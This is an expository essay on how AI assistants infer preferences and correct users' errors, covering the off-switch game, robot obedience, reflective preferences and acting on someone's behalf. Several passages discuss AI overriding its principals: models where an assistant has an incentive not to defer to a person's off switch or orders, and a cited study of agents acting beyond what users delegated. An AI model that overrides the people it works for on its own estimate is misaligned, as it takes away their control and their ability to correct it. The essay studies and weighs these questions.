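Suppose Nora's assistant finds a subscription that she hasn't used for a year. It estimates an 80% chance that she has forgotten it, in which case cancelling is worth 4 to her, and a 20% chance that she wants to keep it, in which case cancelling costs her 6. Cancelling at once is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 on average. Asking is worth 3.2 if she always answers correctly. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, it is worth

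$$0.8 \times 4(1-e) - 0.2 \times 6e = 3.2 - 4.4e$$

so asking is better than cancelling only if *e* is below about 27%. If the interruption itself costs her 0.5, the limit falls to about 16%.

Human error therefore makes asking less valuable. But the assistant may also be wrong about Nora. Suppose the true chance that she has forgotten the subscription is only 50%.

| | Cancel at once | Ask, Nora always right | Ask, Nora wrong 30% of the time |
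|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's estimate | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| True value | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

If Nora answers wrongly 30% of the time, the assistant will calculate that cancelling is slightly better than asking. It will cancel, and she will lose 1 on average, when she could have gained 0.5 if it had asked. Both options are worth less than the assistant estimates, but it overestimates cancelling by much more, because even an unreliable answer can stop some of the mistakes caused by its overconfident model.

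Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{overruled})$$

where π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′(*U*) is the rate at which that probability rises with the action's value. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decision follows the value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if people overruled it at random, like a lightning strike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

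A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot uncertain about everything. In one set of simulations, too much uncertainty made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Their model of human error is Boltzmann choice, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. Nora's takeaways don't fit this model. If the assistant asks her at ten o'clock whether she wants a takeaway, she will say yes however much she will regret it. Her answer doesn't vary with the takeaway's value to her, so π′(*U*) is close to zero and asking achieves nothing. The assistant might learn more by asking on a Sunday afternoon.

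The original game also leaves out differences between what the person and the assistant know. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds them and shows that an assistant can then have an incentive not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person. Giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

### When to obey an order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and acts on its best estimate. It proves that if the second robot has the right model of the person, it does at least as well as the obedient one, and better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. Eventually, the second robot follows an order only when the order is the best choice. People who give worse orders eventually gain more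 from this robot, but the gain takes longer because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

A wrong model can reverse this result. In simulations where the person cared about ten features of each action, a robot that left out some of them could do worse than an obedient one. A robot that considered extra, irrelevant features still did better than the obedient one, and followed orders more often than it would have with the correct list. An assistant that judges spending only by price, use and resale value has left out Nora's mother, so it will treat the $90 as a mistake every month.

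A robot's errors about how careful the person is can matter less. One robot in the study chose whichever preferences made the person's past orders most probable, without using prior beliefs about those preferences. If it overestimated the person's carelessness, it scaled all its estimates by the same factor, so its ranking of the actions stayed the same. The theoretically optimal robot's ranking could change, because it weighed the orders against prior beliefs.

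Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. If its model is complete, a robot of the simpler kind should agree with nearly every order when it treats that order as the first it has received. They had the robot obey ten orders while checking how many it would have refused if it had treated each as the first. If it would have refused too many, it kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

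They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. That seems right for the piano. It is less convincing for the takeaways, because the people they simulated made only random errors, whereas Nora's instructions at ten o'clock are, by her own later account, wrong in the same direction every night.

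### Systems that serve impulses

Many systems learn from people's behaviour without asking them anything. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that restocks itself by learning what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, and has coped by buying only a few small bags. Because the owner always finishes them, the pantry orders larger bags and then more of them. It accurately predicts what the owner will eat, but makes them eat more Doritos than they want to.

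In an *inversion problem*, the designer wants to know about a mental state, such as what someone would choose with more thought, but has data only on behaviour. More data alone will not solve this problem, as the planner and reward theorem would lead us to expect.

Agan and colleagues audited two Facebook programs, one that ranks posts and one that suggests new friends. In the United States, the ranking program placed posts by friends of another race lower, even after the researchers allowed for the user's interest in the content. In India, it placed posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, people valued both groups' posts about equally. The program that suggests new friends, whom people choose more deliberately than posts, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

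This supports the view that the ranking program learned from automatic reactions that people would not endorse. But some people may have been reluctant to admit that they preferred their own group, so the survey answers may not show exactly what they wanted either.

Copying experts creates the same problem. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. The two researchers knew of no program for automating medical judgments that accounted for fatigue, and developers typically didn't record how long the doctor had been working.

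As a partial remedy, they suggest comparing quick behaviour with more deliberate behaviour. People may click on an article without thinking, but reading it to the end takes more commitment. When the two differ, the designer has reason to suspect temptation. A company could also ask a small sample of users what they want, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and use that relationship to estimate what its other users want. Nora's assistant could compare her late-night orders with the shopping lists she writes at weekends.

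Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that giving more weight to deliberate behaviour reduces the bias without removing it. But an imperfect correction can still help. Search engines, for example, improved when their designers accounted for people's habit of clicking the top result just because it is at the top.

### What people would choose on reflection

If behaviour is a poor target, an assistant could aim for what a person would endorse after careful thought. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, define this as the choice someone would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. Writing *D*(*X*) for the person's actual choice in circumstances *X* and *D*\*(*X*) for the considered one, the error is

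$$\varepsilon(X) = D(X) - D^*(X)$$

Leaving people alone makes sense if their error is close to zero. A *nudge*, such as enrolling all employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, makes sense if nearly everyone errs in the same direction. Most people may well save too little, but someone about to be evicted may need to save less. Ludwig and colleagues argue that an assistant can do better than either policy by helping each person work out which direction is right for them.

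Their model for this is Save More Tomorrow, a scheme in which employees could talk to a financial adviser and commit part of their future pay rises to a pension. Of the 315 employees approached, 286 were interested in the help. Among those who met the adviser, 28% increased their savings at once, 56% arranged to start at their next pay rise and 16% made no change. People wanted advice and used it in different ways, but the figures don't measure whether their choices were better.

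Nora could similarly set a monthly limit on takeaways and decide what should happen when she reaches it. The assistant would then enforce her rule instead of acting on its own opinion of her diet.

Ludwig and colleagues propose a test for whether someone has reached a considered judgment. Researchers could give a small random sample of people further information and suggestions, and those who had already thought the matter through should be less likely to change their choices. A stubborn person would pass this test too, so researchers would also need to check that people had taken in the new information.

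### Is there a rational person underneath?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to economists' attempts to recover the preferences people would have without their errors. They argue that these attempts assume an *inner rational agent*, a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology gives us little reason to believe that such an agent exists.

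In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who received the mug first and then considered selling it back valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which price is the mistake.

In one thought experiment, Joe chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. An imagined version of him, SuperReasoner, has the same feelings but perfect knowledge, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. He may still find that neither consideration outweighs the other, in which case he can take whichever is at the front without making an error in reasoning. Correcting all of Joe's errors would then leave his choice dependent on the display, and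 the cafeteria would have no hidden preference to discover.

Infante and colleagues accept that when energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who chooses a more expensive tariff has probably made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of the customer's perceptions. The plumber's invoice provides a similar standard. Nora's takeaways are harder to judge because she enjoys the food at ten o'clock and regrets it at the end of the month, and her pleasure is as real as her regret.

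*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the economists' approach by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. If we need only structural rationality, we can look for a consistent set of preferences without claiming that some inner part of the person already holds them. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) concede that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the writers they criticized, does not fully endorse the approach.

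The structural reply avoids the implausible psychology, but more than one consistent set of preferences may fit the same person. Nora would be consistent if she cooked more, or if she kept ordering takeaways and stopped regretting them. The assistant doesn't need to decide which preferences are really hers if she can decide herself. If she sees the monthly total, remembers how tired she is at ten o'clock and still asks for a limit each time the subject comes up, the assistant can follow that request. If her answer changes with the wording of the question, she may have no settled view, and the assistant should leave her habit alone.

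### The standards of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose assistant should not aim to satisfy preferences, even well-informed ones. Informed preferences are a suitable target when someone's preferences change because they learn facts. Nora, for example, may want to move the piano if she discovers that the storage unit is damp. But people also change what they value, for instance by adopting a new way of life, and their later preferences need not be better informed than their earlier ones. An assistant that tries to satisfy whatever someone wants now may also steer them towards wants that are easier to satisfy.

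One proposal is that an assistant should meet the standards appropriate to its role. For a narrow task such as buying groceries, it may be enough to learn how someone trades price against quality. A general assistant should stay uncertain about people's values and not assume that a preference in one setting applies in another. When someone faces a hard choice, it should help them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It should give weight to the values behind a request and refuse to harm other people.

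These standards can conflict. At ten o'clock, respecting Nora's values may be a reason to mention her limit, while respecting her autonomy is a reason to place the order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society has to work out such details. They also say an assistant would need to learn each user's preferences, so their proposal still requires a good human model.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) turns similar ideals into scoring rules. When a user faces an important decision, it deducts 8 points from an assistant that makes the decision or pushes hard for one option, 4 for subtle steering, and 2 for failing to say that the decision is up to the user. An assistant that pressed Nora to sell the piano would lose 8 points. The benchmark's scale for encouraging learning deducts 7 points for giving a complete solution, which is a better rule for a user who wants to learn budgeting than for one who only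 wants to pay the plumber.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, sets out rules for deciding whether an AI system has distorted a user's actions. Under these rules, a deliberate, informed choice counts as the user's own even if it turns out badly, so losing money on the piano wouldn't prove that Nora had made a mistake.

Letting the user make the final decision may not be enough. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that choosing whether to use an AI system's output doesn't by itself give a person control over the resulting action. If Nora approves forty payments with one tap, she will agree to the $4,500 without noticing it.

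### Correcting people in practice

Engineers have corrected human slips for decades. A system called Do What I Mean, described in 1970, fixed programmers' errors by guessing what they had intended. In *assistive teleoperation*, a person steers a robot that acts on an estimate of their goal instead of executing every shaky movement. Milli and colleagues describe a version by Dragan and Srinivasa that combines the person's input with the robot's prediction. In its simplest form, such a blend is

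$$\text{command} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{input} + \alpha \times \text{prediction}$$

where α is the weight on the prediction. Suppose the person is reaching for a cup, but the joystick points 10 degrees to its left. With α = 0.7, the arm will miss by only 3 degrees. Now suppose the person wants a spoon that lies 10 degrees to the left of the cup, and steers straight at it. If the robot still predicts the cup, the same formula pulls the arm 7 degrees away from the spoon. The robot should therefore intervene less when it is unsure of the goal, and the person needs to be able to see the pull and resist it.

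In *MindZero*, Shunchi Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained assistants to consider several possible goals at once. The assistant watches someone set a table, estimates the probability of each goal and fetches things that should help. If it waits too long, it has little left to contribute, but acting too early on a wrong guess can be much worse. The training rewards guesses that make the person's actions likely, as judged by a planning program or a language model. The assistant worked well enough to help people in real time in a household simulation, but its guesses could still be wrong for someone who often acts against their own goals.

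Sometimes a clearer explanation is enough to correct an error. Ludwig and colleagues describe a study in New York City, where 47% of people who received a summons for a minor offence missed their court date. When Fishbane and colleagues moved the time and place of the hearing to near the top of the form, missed appearances fell by seven percentage points. Some people who had seemed to be avoiding court had evidently misunderstood the form, but most of the problem remained.

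A mistaken correction does more harm when an assistant can act on its own. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 261 incidents in which AI systems went beyond what users understood they had delegated, and links 91 of them to greater autonomy. These included cases where agents acted on people or matters that the request hadn't covered. The incidents don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, but they are a reason to limit corrections made without telling the user.

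*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) recommends that an assistant's questions reflect how uncertain it is and the consequences of a mistake. It also warns against treating every dismissed suggestion as a permanent preference, or every accepted one as evidence that it helped. If Nora ignores a reminder about her takeaway limit because a friend is visiting, she hasn't necessarily abandoned the limit. The survey suggests testing whether people can notice, cancel and recover from mistaken help. A one-hour delay on unusually large payments would give Nora a chance to do all three.

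### Acting in someone's place

Suppose Nora spends a month in hospital and can't answer questions, so the assistant runs her affairs. It should renew the piano's storage, because she has made her wishes clear and would be upset to come home and find the piano gone. Copying her choice is loyal here, even though outsiders think it foolish. Infante and colleagues observe that people who know their choices depend on context may still want those who act for them to respect those choices.

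If Nora often pays her credit card late because she forgets, her assistant should pay on time. Nothing suggests that she wants to pay late, and copying the habit would only cost her money. Limiting unusual actions, as a quantilizer does, would not prevent this error, since paying late is what she usually does.

Medical decisions can be much harder. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers were inconsistent. The doctor would fit prospect theory to the answers, remove the effects that the proposal treats as biases, such as giving extra weight to losses, and use the corrected values to choose the treatment.

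Suppose an operation has a 60% chance of an improvement worth 10 to the patient and a 40% chance of a decline worth −8. If the patient's answers give losses double weight, the operation is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 × 0.4 × 8 = −0.4, and the doctor should not operate. Removing the extra weight raises the value to 2.8, which turns the refusal into consent. This leads to a better decision if the patient's fear of getting worse was an error, but if it was what mattered most to them, the doctor has overridden their wishes.

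Infante and colleagues would let a doctor use such a model as a practical way to make sense of inconsistent answers, as long as nobody claims it reveals the patient's true preferences. That limit is a reason to ask people in advance, while they can still explain which of their answers they stand by.

Copying errors can also deceive other people. For example, the assistant might answer a friend's email to Nora with her usual misspellings so that the friend will think she wrote the reply. If the friend knows that an assistant is writing, there is little reason to include the misspellings. They would be harmless in a simulation of Nora used to test a chatbot.

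An assistant may harm people by copying someone too closely. Suppose a manager has tended to reply more warmly to job applicants who resemble the manager, and now delegates those replies to an assistant. If the assistant imitated the manager faithfully, it would repeat this pattern with every applicant. The manager may not endorse the pattern, just as the people in the Facebook audit did not seem to endorse theirs, but it would be unfair to the applicants either way.
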